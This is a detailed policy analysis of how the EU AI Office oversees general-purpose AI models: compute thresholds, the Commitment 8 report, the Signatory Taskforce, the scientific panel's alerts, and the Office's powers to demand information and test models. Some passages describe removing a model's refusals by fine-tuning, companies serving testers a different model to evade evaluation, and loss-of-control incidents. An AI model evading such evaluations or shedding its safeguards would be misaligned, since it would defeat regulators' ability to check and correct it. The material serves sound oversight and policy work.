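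The JRC says the work informed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on who has duties under the general-purpose rules, but does not trace individual passages to individual studies. The guidelines rely heavily on compute and use it in two rough tests. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

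The second test is based on compute, unlike the one in the JRC's report on modified models, which is based on changes in behaviour. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and another firm uses 3 × 10^23 to train away its refusals. That is 1% of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold in the guidelines, so the second firm would not normally become a provider. Yet the modified model may now answer dangerous questions that the original refused, a change that a test based on behaviour could detect.

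The Commission had good practical reasons to prefer compute. A firm can work out its share of compute before it starts modifying a model, while a behavioural rule would need agreed tests, a limit on how much a model's behaviour may change, and someone to test every modified model. With thousands of firms fine-tuning models, that would be a heavy burden and would add very little safety in most cases. But the rule is a compromise, and the Commission could draw on the research on behaviour if small modifications start to cause serious harm.

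The reports on capabilities, benchmarks and reach have a more immediate use in deciding which models pose systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, based on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that include the results of capability tests and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. To designate a smaller but very capable model, the Commission would need a defensible way to measure capability, and the company would probably challenge a method that the Office had invented for that case.

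The JRC released the collection on 14 October 2025, almost three months after the guidelines, so people who answered the Commission's public consultation on the guidelines could not compare its proposals with the finished collection. If the JRC published such studies first, outsiders could point out errors while the Commission could still correct them.

### The report on Commitment 8

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines Commitment 8, which concerns the people inside a company who answer for systemic risk. The report aims to establish how a company should interpret the commitment and what it should do first.

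Most of the analysis deals with Measure 8.1, where the report finds the greatest need for clarification. The measure divides responsibility into four parts:

- Risk oversight: supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, typically through a committee of the board.
- Risk ownership: managing the risks directly, a job for the executives who run research and products.
- Risk support and monitoring: helping those executives and checking on them, for example as chief risk officer.
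- Risk assurance: telling the board whether the whole arrangement works, for example through internal audit.

Measure 8.2 also requires that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, which is much vaguer.

The report applies three standard methods of legal interpretation. Literal interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation considers the surrounding text and related law, and teleological interpretation considers the rule's purpose. The report also considers two general principles of EU law. Proportionality means a duty should not go further than its aim requires. *Effet utile* (French for "useful effect") means a lawyer should prefer a reading that gives the rule practical effect.

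The choice of method matters, for example, if a company's chief scientist both runs model development and monitors systemic risk. On a literal reading, the company has a fair defence, because Measure 8.1 lets it fit the allocation of responsibilities to its own structure. The Code says that risk monitors should not also run research or product development, but only in a passage on when the measure is presumed to be fulfilled, so the company may argue that other arrangements are also acceptable.

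A systematic reading weakens that defence. The measure lists ownership and monitoring as separate responsibilities, which would be odd if the drafters had expected the same person to hold both. The arrangement looks even worse on a teleological reading, because monitoring is useful when someone can report problems without damaging their own project, and the chief scientist would have to report on their own work. Proportionality might excuse the arrangement at a company with 20 employees, but it would be a poor excuse at one with thousands.

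The report then compares all three measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries, which gives the Office a benchmark that AI companies did not set. Measure 8.1 closely resembles the "three lines" model used by banks and many other large organisations. In that model, managers own the risks of their business, a separate risk function checks the managers, and internal auditors check both. A company that called this separation unworkable would have to explain why so many others manage it.

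The comparison has limits because AI companies have a much shorter record to learn from. Air crash investigators can often establish which check failed and why, and airlines have learned from many such cases. Even if a measure is good practice elsewhere, it may not have been shown to prevent accidents in companies that train AI models. The case for Measure 8.1 is strong mainly because self-review is a weakness in almost any organisation.

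Finally, the report uses its legal analysis and the comparison to make recommendations, with priorities for each of the three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A company already has to describe in its Safety and Security Framework how it allocates responsibilities, so an official can compare that description with the checklist. The checklist partly makes up for the loss of the performance indicators, but a company could satisfy every item and still overrule its risk officer whenever a launch was at stake.

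The official catalogue lists the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology (DG CNECT), which includes the AI Office, as author of the Commitment 8 report and names no individuals. The Code, by contrast, names its chairs. Citing the report as independent research therefore requires knowing who wrote it and on what terms. If the regulator wrote it, the reasoning could still be good, but it would be the regulator's interpretation of its own rulebook rather than outside evidence.

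Commitment 8 also suits this kind of study unusually well, because lawyers can analyse the text and other industries have dealt with the same problem for decades. The same method would achieve less for Commitment 4, under which companies decide how much risk is acceptable, because analysing the words "acceptable risk" will not show how much help with a biological weapon is too much. For that commitment, the Office needs research on the risks themselves, such as GovAI's work on biological misuse, and a political judgement.

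### The Signatory Taskforce

Companies also discuss the Code with the Office directly. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories set up the Signatory Taskforce to help apply the Code consistently. The same page lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

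Werner (2026) reports in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* that the AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which most signatories have joined. The Office must call at least one meeting a year and can call more, on its own initiative or at the members' request. Members discuss new research and technical developments. They may also comment on draft guidance, but this does not replace the Office's public consultations. The Office has published the Taskforce's rules of procedure, known as the Vademecum, with a list of members. It has promised to register meetings and publish high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality.

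The Taskforce is a sensible way to find out where the Code is unclear. Twenty companies applying the same measure will find its ambiguities faster than officials reading it, and the Office can give them all the same answer. But the Taskforce is a poor source of independent research, because every member has a stake in the outcome.

The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered "marginal-risk" clauses, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. That stake is large on this subject. Such a clause in a company's Framework allows it to go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. The argument is that another dangerous model adds little to the existing danger. The Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

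Under these clauses, if company A releases a risky model, company B may cite it to justify releasing its own, and company C can then cite both. Each release adds little risk compared with the one before, but together they could leave the public much worse off than if all three had kept to their original limits. Every company taking part might want to keep this option, so the Office would benefit from hearing from people who have no model to release. But outsiders have little to comment on if a public summary mentions "exceptional circumstances" without defining them.

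The Taskforce may gather views from third parties, so the rule for inviting them matters. If invitations required a large majority, a minority of companies could keep out a well-informed critic. A simple majority would make that harder, but companies would still decide who may criticise them. The Office could avoid this problem by reserving the right, as chair, to invite any expert it considers useful, and by publishing the names of those invited. Members could still discuss trade secrets in a closed part of the meeting.

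### How the channels compare

| Channel | Who sets the question | Who pays | Who may answer | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting of the Code | AI Office, then the chairs | Chairs worked unpaid | About 1,000 participants who met the entry conditions | All three drafts and the final text |
| JRC expert pool | JRC, with the AI Office | Commission, through the JRC | Experts in the pool | Six reports, released after the guidelines |
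| Commitment 8 report | Presumably DG CNECT | Presumably DG CNECT | The report's authors | The full report |
| Signatory Taskforce | AI Office and members | Members, for their own staff | Signatories that join, and any third parties they hear | Rules, member list and short summaries |

The Office or another part of the Commission helps set the research question every time. That is reasonable, since the Office knows what it needs to enforce the law, but it makes the research less likely to examine weaknesses the Office has not noticed or would rather not discuss. For example, a study of how to interpret Commitment 8 would not normally cover whether the Office has enough staff to check compliance with it.

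Payment from the Commission threatens researchers' independence less than payment from companies would. A researcher who hopes for another Commission contract may soften criticism of the Commission but has no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI. Unpaid work is easier for people with secure university posts or generous employers, who can spend months on it, while a small charity may not be able to spare anyone.

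The Taskforce is the most closed of the four and the only one that meets regularly, so the Office is likely to hear from companies more often than from independent researchers. The Office can correct this by openly asking for expert input, as it did for its 2026 workshop on outside evaluators, and it later published a report on that workshop. A standing call for evidence on each commitment would go further by letting researchers submit findings when they have them, without waiting for the Office to ask.

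### What legal weight an expert report has

The AI Act is legally binding on providers, but a published report is not, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that even following the Code does not discharge a company's duties under the Act. A report that interprets the Code has less authority still, so completing the Commitment 8 checklist does not prove that a company complies with Commitment 8, let alone with Article 55.

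A company would also struggle to argue that it had relied on a promise in the report. EU courts can protect a company that relied on precise and unconditional assurances from a public authority, but general recommendations in a study would rarely qualify. The Office could not fine a company merely for leaving an item on the checklist undone, because it would have to show a breach of the Act.

The report will probably matter more in practice than this suggests. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a provider that followed published advice in good faith would be hard to call negligent. One that ignored the advice without reasons of its own would be in a weaker position. The report also constrains the Office, because a provider would ask why if an official rejected an arrangement recommended in a study published under DG CNECT's name.

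The Commission can give research more force by adopting its conclusions in guidelines. Guidelines do not bind the Court either, but they show companies how the Commission reads the law, and the Commission would need a good reason to depart from them in a particular case. If the Commission thinks the Commitment 8 checklist is right, it should consult on the main points and then put them into guidelines. Companies would know what the Commission expects, and critics could challenge the checklist before the Office began to rely on it.

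## What can the scientific panel of independent experts do?

The AI Office can also call on a permanent panel of 60 outside scientists, provided for in Article 68 of the AI Act. Unlike researchers commissioned to write a study, panel members can formally warn the Office about a particular model and ask it to obtain a company's documents. The Office decides what to do in both cases, so the panel's influence depends on how good its evidence is and how willing officials are to act on it.

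According to the European Commission's *Recital 151*, the panel mainly supports the Office's monitoring of general-purpose models. Members also help develop evaluation methods and advise on which models pose systemic risk. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules for AI products in each member state, can ask the panel for help if the Office agrees that the request is necessary and the panel has the capacity.

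### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for the panel. The Commission selects members from people who answer a public call, and for the first term it chose the maximum of 60. It must appoint at least one and at most three nationals of each EU member state, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as long as suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these 30 countries, leaving at most 12 places for people from elsewhere. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission prefers the one from the under-represented gender.

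The European Commission's list of members has 49 nationals of those countries, including at least one from every EU member state, and 11 nationals of other countries, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Miles Brundage of the United States. The places for people from other countries were almost full, and much of the expertise on the most advanced models is in the United States and Britain, so the quota may have kept out some well-qualified people.

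The quota covers nationality, not employer. According to the University of Cambridge, five panel members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of one of its research centres. The five are nationals of five different EU countries. This overlap is not improper, but people who have worked together often share assumptions about which risks matter most, and a nationality quota does not correct for that.

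Candidates for the panel needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and proven expertise in at least one of the eight areas listed in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). These areas range from human uplift studies and cyberattacks to the measurement of training compute. An official needs this knowledge to notice that a company has left an important test out of its Model Report.

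Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They sit in a personal capacity, not as representatives. The Advisory Forum, by contrast, elected one co-chair for its commercial members and one for the rest, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

Small teams do most of the panel's work. For each task, the Commission consults the chair and may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre provide the secretariat, which handles conflicts of interest and incoming requests. Only rapporteurs and contributors receive a fee, and only for tasks that the Office has requested. The panel currently has five areas of work. If each became one requested task with its own team of three, 15 members would earn a fee and the other 45 could claim only their expenses.

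### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning about a model. Suppose several members test a public chatbot themselves and find that it helps novices plan work with a dangerous pathogen far more than its developer has admitted. They would proceed as follows.

1. They check that they have grounds. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.
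2. They start work. Members can decide to prepare an alert at any time, without an invitation from the Office.
3. They write the alert, which must name a contact point at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. They can attach evidence they gathered themselves, such as their test results.
4. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 on a full panel of 60.
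5. The panel sends the alert to the Office through a secure online system, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
6. The Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. These let it demand information, evaluate the model and ask the provider to take measures. It must inform the AI Board before it acts. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

The panel's alert that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk matters most when the model falls below the compute threshold. The alert can lead the Commission to designate the model anyway (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026), and the provider would then have the extra duties in Article 55.

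An alert requires little evidence, only "reason to suspect", but the 31 votes it needs may be hard to get. The Implementing Regulation justifies this majority by an alert's possible consequences for the provider. The requirement also stops a small group with strong views from speaking for the whole panel. However, few members will be specialists in any one danger. In the biological case, perhaps ten could judge the evidence for themselves, and they would have to persuade at least 21 colleagues who work on other subjects.

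The Regulation refers to a majority of the members, not of those voting, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If ten members had to stand aside because of conflicts of interest, the alert would apparently still need 31 votes, or 62% of the remaining 50. The panel's rules of procedure may soften this, because they can provide for a silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing.

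The two-week deadline runs only from the receipt of a complete alert, so the Office can postpone it by asking for more information. If the panel sent an alert on 1 March and the Office asked for more information on 12 March, the alert would no longer count as complete. If the panel answered on 26 March, the Office would have until 9 April. The Regulation does not limit how often the Office may ask.

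A more serious weakness is that the Office does not have to explain why it closed an alert or tell the AI Board that it received one. Thirty-one scientists could warn of a danger to the public and be told only that the file was closed. The Office should routinely give its reasons to the panel and the Board, which it could do without a change in the law.

If the Office acts on the warning, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. Officials can then draw on some of the panel's expertise when they decide what to ask the company.

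### Asking for a company's documents

The panel members in the biological example know only what the public chatbot does. They need the company's records to learn how the developer tested its helpful-only version and how long the testers had. The panel has no power to demand those records and can only ask the Commission to do so.

The rapporteur for one of the panel's tasks must make the request, and at least a third of the members, or 20 on a full panel, must authorise it. Under Article 15 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, the rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the team from doing its task. They must also show that the request goes no further than the task requires in the amount, scope, detail and type of information. The Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of the company's trade secrets.

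A request for every document on biological testing would probably fail. The rapporteur would do better to ask for the model version, the time allowed and the full scores for one named evaluation, and to explain why the panel cannot judge the risk without them. Requiring such specific requests is reasonable, but it favours companies that leave things out, because the rapporteur can only describe a test precisely if the panel knows about it. To find out about a suspected test that the company never mentioned, the rapporteur has to ask a broader question, such as which biological evaluations the company ran in a given period, and argue that nothing narrower would do.

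The Office must process a complete request within two weeks. If it agrees, it prepares a formal request for information, which the Commission sends to the provider in the usual way. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. It also reports regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions, so the member states could at least see a pattern of refusals.

After the company has answered, the Office can still withhold the documents from the panel if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality. The panel may therefore see none of them, even if the company hands over everything the panel wanted. Before seeing any documents, the rapporteur must also promise to use the information only for the stated purpose and describe how the team will keep it confidential.

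Even when the Office grants access, it does so for a limited time and only to the rapporteur and the two contributors. Limiting access to these three is the hardest part of the procedure to reconcile with an alert, because if the file convinces them that the model is dangerous, they still need 28 more votes from colleagues who cannot read it.

The restriction makes sense because a file on biological testing may contain dangerous information, and 60 people at dozens of institutions are more likely to leak it than three. But all 60 have signed a declaration of confidentiality, so the Office could approve a short summary for the whole panel, with the test results and the team's conclusions but no laboratory details or trade secrets. Teams should also mention a possible alert when they state the purpose of their request, so that nobody can later object that they used the documents for something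 else.

### Thematic hearings

The panel can also hold hearings with outsiders to gather evidence for its opinions and alerts. Three members are enough to propose one. The chair may then ask the secretariat to organise it, and according to the call for members, the secretariat has to agree. The Commission must publish who took part and the hearing's conclusions.

Hearings are a good way to learn about methods. Before asking a company for its records, a team could hear from several specialists on what a competent biological evaluation involves. Officials could then compare a Model Report with the published conclusions, which would also be available to researchers who have never had contact with the Office.

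These events are a poor way to learn what a particular company did. The Regulation gives the panel no power to summon anyone, so a company can decline to come or send someone who knows little about the tests. The Office's whistleblower channel is a better place for an employee to report wrongdoing, because the list of participants at these events is public.

### What the panel has done so far

| Date | Event |
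|---|---|
| 7 March 2025 | The Commission adopts the Implementing Regulation |
| 16 June 2025 | The call for members opens |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties begin |
| 14 September 2025 | Applications close |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission appoints the panel |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 9 October 2026 | Special meeting on loss of control |
| 23 November 2026 | Second regular meeting, the first in person |

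The Commission originally wanted the panel to start much earlier. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts, starting in August 2025, to monitor models during the year before it had full powers of investigation. The plan was also meant to encourage companies to adopt the Code, since they could expect some scrutiny even in that first year.

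In practice, there was no panel to issue an alert for ten of the interim period's twelve months. Applications were still open when the period began, and the Commission took eight and a half months after they closed to appoint anyone. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026.

The legal basis for the plan was also doubtful. Article 90 applies only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. The Commission evidently believed the Office could act on alerts before then, but a company might well have disagreed.

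The panel has been busier since the autumn. At its special meeting on 9 October, it discussed incidents in which companies had lost control of their models, whether people can still monitor how models behave, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. Members then contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The chair briefed the AI Board in mid-November (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026).

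On 23 November the Office told members about its first enforcement actions and where it needed scientific advice. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the five areas in which the panel discussed its first work:

- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

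The last four cover the four dangers that every signatory of the Code must examine, so the panel's work should help officials who read Model Reports. But almost six months after its appointment, the panel was still deciding what that work would be. Evaluations would be a good place to start, because the Office needs common tests to compare companies.

The Commission had not announced a qualified alert by early December 2026. No alert appears in its list of the panel's activities, last updated on 5 November, or in its account of the November meeting. Uuk (2026) covered the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in some detail in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November, but did not report an alert. There has therefore probably been none, but the Office could have received one and closed it in private, because the Regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations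 without naming alerts.

The lack of an alert is little reason to criticize the panel, since officials already knew about the loss-of-control incidents from the news and did not need the panel's permission to investigate. An alert would have set them a deadline, but the members probably achieved more by improving the questions. The real test of the panel will come when it sees a danger that the Office has missed or would prefer to leave alone.

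Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three non-profit organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with support from researchers including Stuart Russell. The organisations argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The panel's members can advise on how to check a claim about training compute, but the panel has neither the staff nor the right of access to do the checking itself.

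### Is the panel independent of the companies?

During their term, members may not work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the October 2024 draft required members to have no conflicts of interest at all, and the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers. For most other interests, the final rule requires only a public declaration.

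| Interest | Does the rule bar it? | When must a member declare it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current job or contract with a provider | Yes, if it could affect independence | Always |
| Past job or consultancy | No | If it was within the past five years |
| Research funding for the member or their institution | Not automatically | If it was within the past five years |
| Shares | No | Above €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5% of the votes |
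| Interests of a spouse, parent or child | Not automatically | If they could appear to undermine the member's independence |
| Job with a provider after the term | No | If it is already planned |

A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. Commission officials review the declaration and can reject the candidate, keep them out of certain meetings or drafting work, or require them to abstain from a vote. This safeguard therefore depends largely on how carefully officials review each case, and outsiders can read the declarations but not the reasoning behind each decision.

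Somebody who left a developer a month before applying could join the panel, and so could a professor whose laboratory had relied on a developer's grants for years. The rule may also not cover employees of an evaluation company that developers pay, because they have no contract of their own with a developer, even though their salaries may depend on developers' payments.

The Commission had a sensible reason to accept some experts with past ties to developers. People who know how developers test their most advanced models have often learned this by working for or alongside one. Banning anyone with such a past would make the panel look more independent but leave it less able to spot a weak test. A former employee of company A can stay out of tasks about company A and still be very useful on company B.

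That solution does not work for shares. A member with a stake in company A may also gain if its competitor, company B, becomes the subject of an alert, so it isn't enough to keep that member away from company A. The threshold is also generous, since someone with €9,000 in each of five developers would have €45,000 at stake without reaching it, although the form ends with a general question about anything else that might undermine independence. The Commission could bar members from owning shares in companies that develop models with systemic risk, and very few good candidates would turn down a place because of it.

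Members can also be independent of providers without being neutral. A member may have campaigned for stricter rules, or work for a think tank with a firm position on them. LexisNexis notes that the Regulation does not expressly treat work for think tanks or rightsholders as a problem. The form covers such positions, which is probably enough, because an expert without opinions on AI risk would be hard to find and of little use.

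### Is it independent of the Office?

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 68*, the experts "shall neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" in their work. But the Commission selects them, decides whether to renew their terms, assigns the paid tasks, and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The panel votes on its rules of procedure, but the secretariat proposes them and must agree to the result.

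The Commission can also dismiss members under the Regulation if they resign, lose their independence or breach confidentiality. The call for members adds a vaguer ground, that they are "no longer capable of contributing effectively" to the panel's discussions. A member who irritated the Office might worry about being dismissed on that ground. The Commission should rely only on the grounds in the Regulation, which is the binding text.

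None of this matters much while the panel and the Office want the same thing, as they seem to have done over OpenAI and Anthropic. It would matter if the Commission were reluctant to confront a large American company during a trade dispute and the panel had evidence against that company's model. Most members have secure jobs elsewhere and little to fear from losing a part-time role, so they would probably speak up. But they might have only public evidence to rely on.

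The members' best protection is their right to prepare alerts on their own initiative, since the Office cannot stop them from voting on one. But the Office pays only for tasks it has requested, so they would have to do this work in their own time. They may also lack a rapporteur, because the Commission appoints one, and only a rapporteur can ask for a company's documents. Members acting alone can therefore warn the Office about what they have found in a public product, but they need its cooperation to obtain the company's documents.

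The Office could fix most of this without new legislation. It could promise to formally request any piece of work that 20 members support, and to have the Commission appoint a rapporteur for it. The team would then receive its fee and could ask for documents. The fee should not depend on whether an alert follows, because that would give members a financial reason to issue one. At the November meeting, the Office invited members to propose topics for future work and discuss them with its staff, and this promise would be a good one to start with.

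## How can the AI Office demand information and test models itself?

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to obtain evidence that a company does not want to share. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act set out its powers, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detailed rules on evaluations and fines. The evaluation rules took effect on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

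### From a conversation to a fine

The Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and may use its formal powers where these are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information than signatories and will have to give more detail.

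| Step | When it is available | What the Office or Commission must state | What the company must do | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | At any time | Nothing prescribed | Nothing; taking part is voluntary | None |
| Structured dialogue | Before a formal request for information, access or measures | Nothing prescribed | Nothing; taking part is voluntary | None, but a formal request may follow |
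| Request for information (Article 91) | To check compliance, or to support a task of the scientific panel | Legal basis, purpose, information wanted, deadline and possible fines | Supply correct and complete information | Fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, after consulting the AI Board | Legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline, possible fines and form of access | Give access to the model | Fine |
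| Requested measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | The measures it wants | Carry them out | Fine |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Its preliminary findings | Nothing; it may reply in writing | Not applicable |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The €15 million figure is higher for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it. A 3% fine would cost Google's parent company, Alphabet, more than €9 billion by Christoph's estimate.

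Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has requested is insufficient, but it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk without meeting that condition. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted the evaluation rules to describe access to a model as a last resort. That is a fair description of a compliance check. But if officials suspect that a model on sale could help someone make a pathogen, they shouldn't have to request information and wait for a reply before testing it.

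A company that gives a false answer to an Article 91 request about a model risks a fine, but it is less clear that the Commission could fine it for giving the same answer in voluntary talks. Officials should therefore repeat any important question about a model in a formal request. The law is stricter for certain AI systems. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, a company may decline a simple request for information about these systems, but if it replies, it can be fined for misleading the Office.

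Article 93 gives the Office another reason to run its own tests. The Commission can ask a company for extra safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so a worrying Model Report is not enough. Oddly, the article does not set this condition for restricting or recalling the model, which are harsher steps.

A company can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case without a finding that they broke the rules. Commitments could put new safeguards in place quickly, but the public might never learn whether the company had broken the law.

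### What access the Office can demand

The evaluation rules list several forms of access. Each allows a different kind of test:

- **Programming interface (API):** testers send the model large numbers of prompts and record its answers.
- **Model weights:** testers examine the numbers the model learned in training, or train it further so that it stops refusing.
- **Source code:** testers read the software that runs the model, which may include its filters.
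- **Hosting infrastructure:** testers check which version is running and what surrounds it.
- **System state:** testers inspect and change the model's working conditions during an interaction.
- **Employee-level access:** testers use the internal versions and tools that the company's own staff use.

The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, tools, components, conditions and time limit for access, and the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The decision may also set minimum requirements for connection speed and the number of requests the connection can handle. Without these requirements, a company could make a thorough test impossible without refusing access, for example by allowing only 100 prompts a day.

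The industry objected most strongly to sharing weights. BSA (2026), a software association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that weights are prime targets for spies and criminals, and that an EU demand for them would encourage similar demands from less trustworthy governments. It thought API access with audit trails, joint testing or a secure environment under the developer's control would be enough. Keeping a copy of the weights on a government server would add to the risk of theft. Testers could avoid this by working with the weights on the developer's own machines, which the evaluation rules allow. The Office should normally choose that arrangement and ask for a copy only if the company obstructs the test.

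The same choice affects which version of a model the Office can test. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute asked for an explicit right to test models both with and without their safeguards, but the final text does not contain one. The Office still has a good argument for access to a helpful-only version, because a company's staff can often use one and the rules cover every level of access that employees have.

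### Keeping the company out of the test

The Commission can require a company to switch off any logs that would record officials' access to its model, to the extent that the evaluation needs this. Otherwise, the company might learn the officials' questions and adjust the model's answers. The company must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the test.

CCIA Europe objected that the AI Act requires companies to protect their most capable models against cyberattack, and that logs are part of that protection. BSA added that a company without logs could not check whether officials had used their access only for the stated purpose. Both points are reasonable, especially if the testers have access to weights. The Office could have an independent third party keep sealed logs, which the company could open only after a suspected breach. This would leave a record of any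 theft without revealing the test questions.

Even with the logs switched off, a company may recognise the testers' accounts and give them a slightly different model. To detect this, officials could send some of the same prompts through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers. Answers vary somewhat by chance, so officials would need enough prompts to tell random variation from a real difference.

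### Who does the testing

The Office's staff can run an evaluation, or the Commission can appoint outside experts to do it. It can choose them in three ways:

1. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and use it to build a standing list.
2. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
3. It can hire experts through public procurement, a method it also used in 2025 when it invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety.

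Panel members appointed to evaluate a model get access to it that they lack when they prepare a qualified alert. CCIA Europe objected to appointing them, partly because the panel's job is to warn the Office about risks. An expert who voted for an alert has some stake in finding it justified. The Office could usually avoid this conflict by choosing a member who did not vote for the alert.

The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one during at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider any evaluations the expert has already done for the Commission. CCIA Europe had warned that one expert might test several competitors' models and leak secrets between them. But previous evaluations are the best evidence that someone can do the work, so the Office should hesitate to count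 them against a candidate.

None of these ties automatically excludes an expert, and the rules don't stop experts from joining a provider after the evaluation. An expert who hopes for a job at the company may hesitate to report that its model is dangerous. Uuk proposed a 12-month ban on such moves. Uuk also proposed stricter rules on past ties, but these would start only in August 2028 because so few qualified people work outside the industry today. The ban would have been worth adopting, and it would have shrunk the pool of candidates much less than a ban on everyone who had recently worked for a developer.

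### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes it at length, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* gives a shorter account. The table compares the draft with what three responses requested and with the text adopted in July.

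| Subject | March draft | What respondents sought | July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms of access | Included weights, source code and employee-level access | CCIA Europe: prefer APIs. BSA: remove all three | All remain, but access must suit the evaluation's objectives |
| Logs | Company may have to "disable and remove" them | CCIA Europe and BSA: drop the power. Uuk: keep it | Company may have to "disable" them |
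| Experts' interests | No declaration required | Uuk: public declarations covering three years | Declaration required |
| Challenge to an expert | No formal right | CCIA Europe: a right to object | Company may submit reasoned observations |
| Emergency measures | Available before proceedings open | CCIA Europe: remove them. Uuk: allow them later too | Available before proceedings open |
| Time to answer findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks | At least 21 days |
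| Form of answer | In writing, up to 50 pages | BSA: a right to an oral hearing | In writing, up to 50 pages |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | CCIA Europe: only with significant new evidence | Those words are gone, but the list of grounds is still open-ended |
| Publication of results | No provision | Uuk: redacted summaries | No provision |

The companies gained more on procedure than on access. The new minimum reply time is exactly halfway between the draft's and the one CCIA Europe wanted, but the Commission kept every form of access that BSA wanted to remove. Other respondents may have asked for the same changes, so it is impossible to tell whose comments persuaded the Commission.

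The companies' best legal argument concerned emergency measures. The Commission can take steps such as keeping a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it has preliminary grounds to think the company broke the law. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act grants this power only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot create new powers. It also pointed out that the draft gave the company no right to be heard first, and the final text does not add one. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. That argument might succeed, but a company ordered to withdraw its main product would almost certainly go to court, so the Office should use the emergency power only when it cannot wait for an evaluation.

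### If the Commission wants to impose a fine

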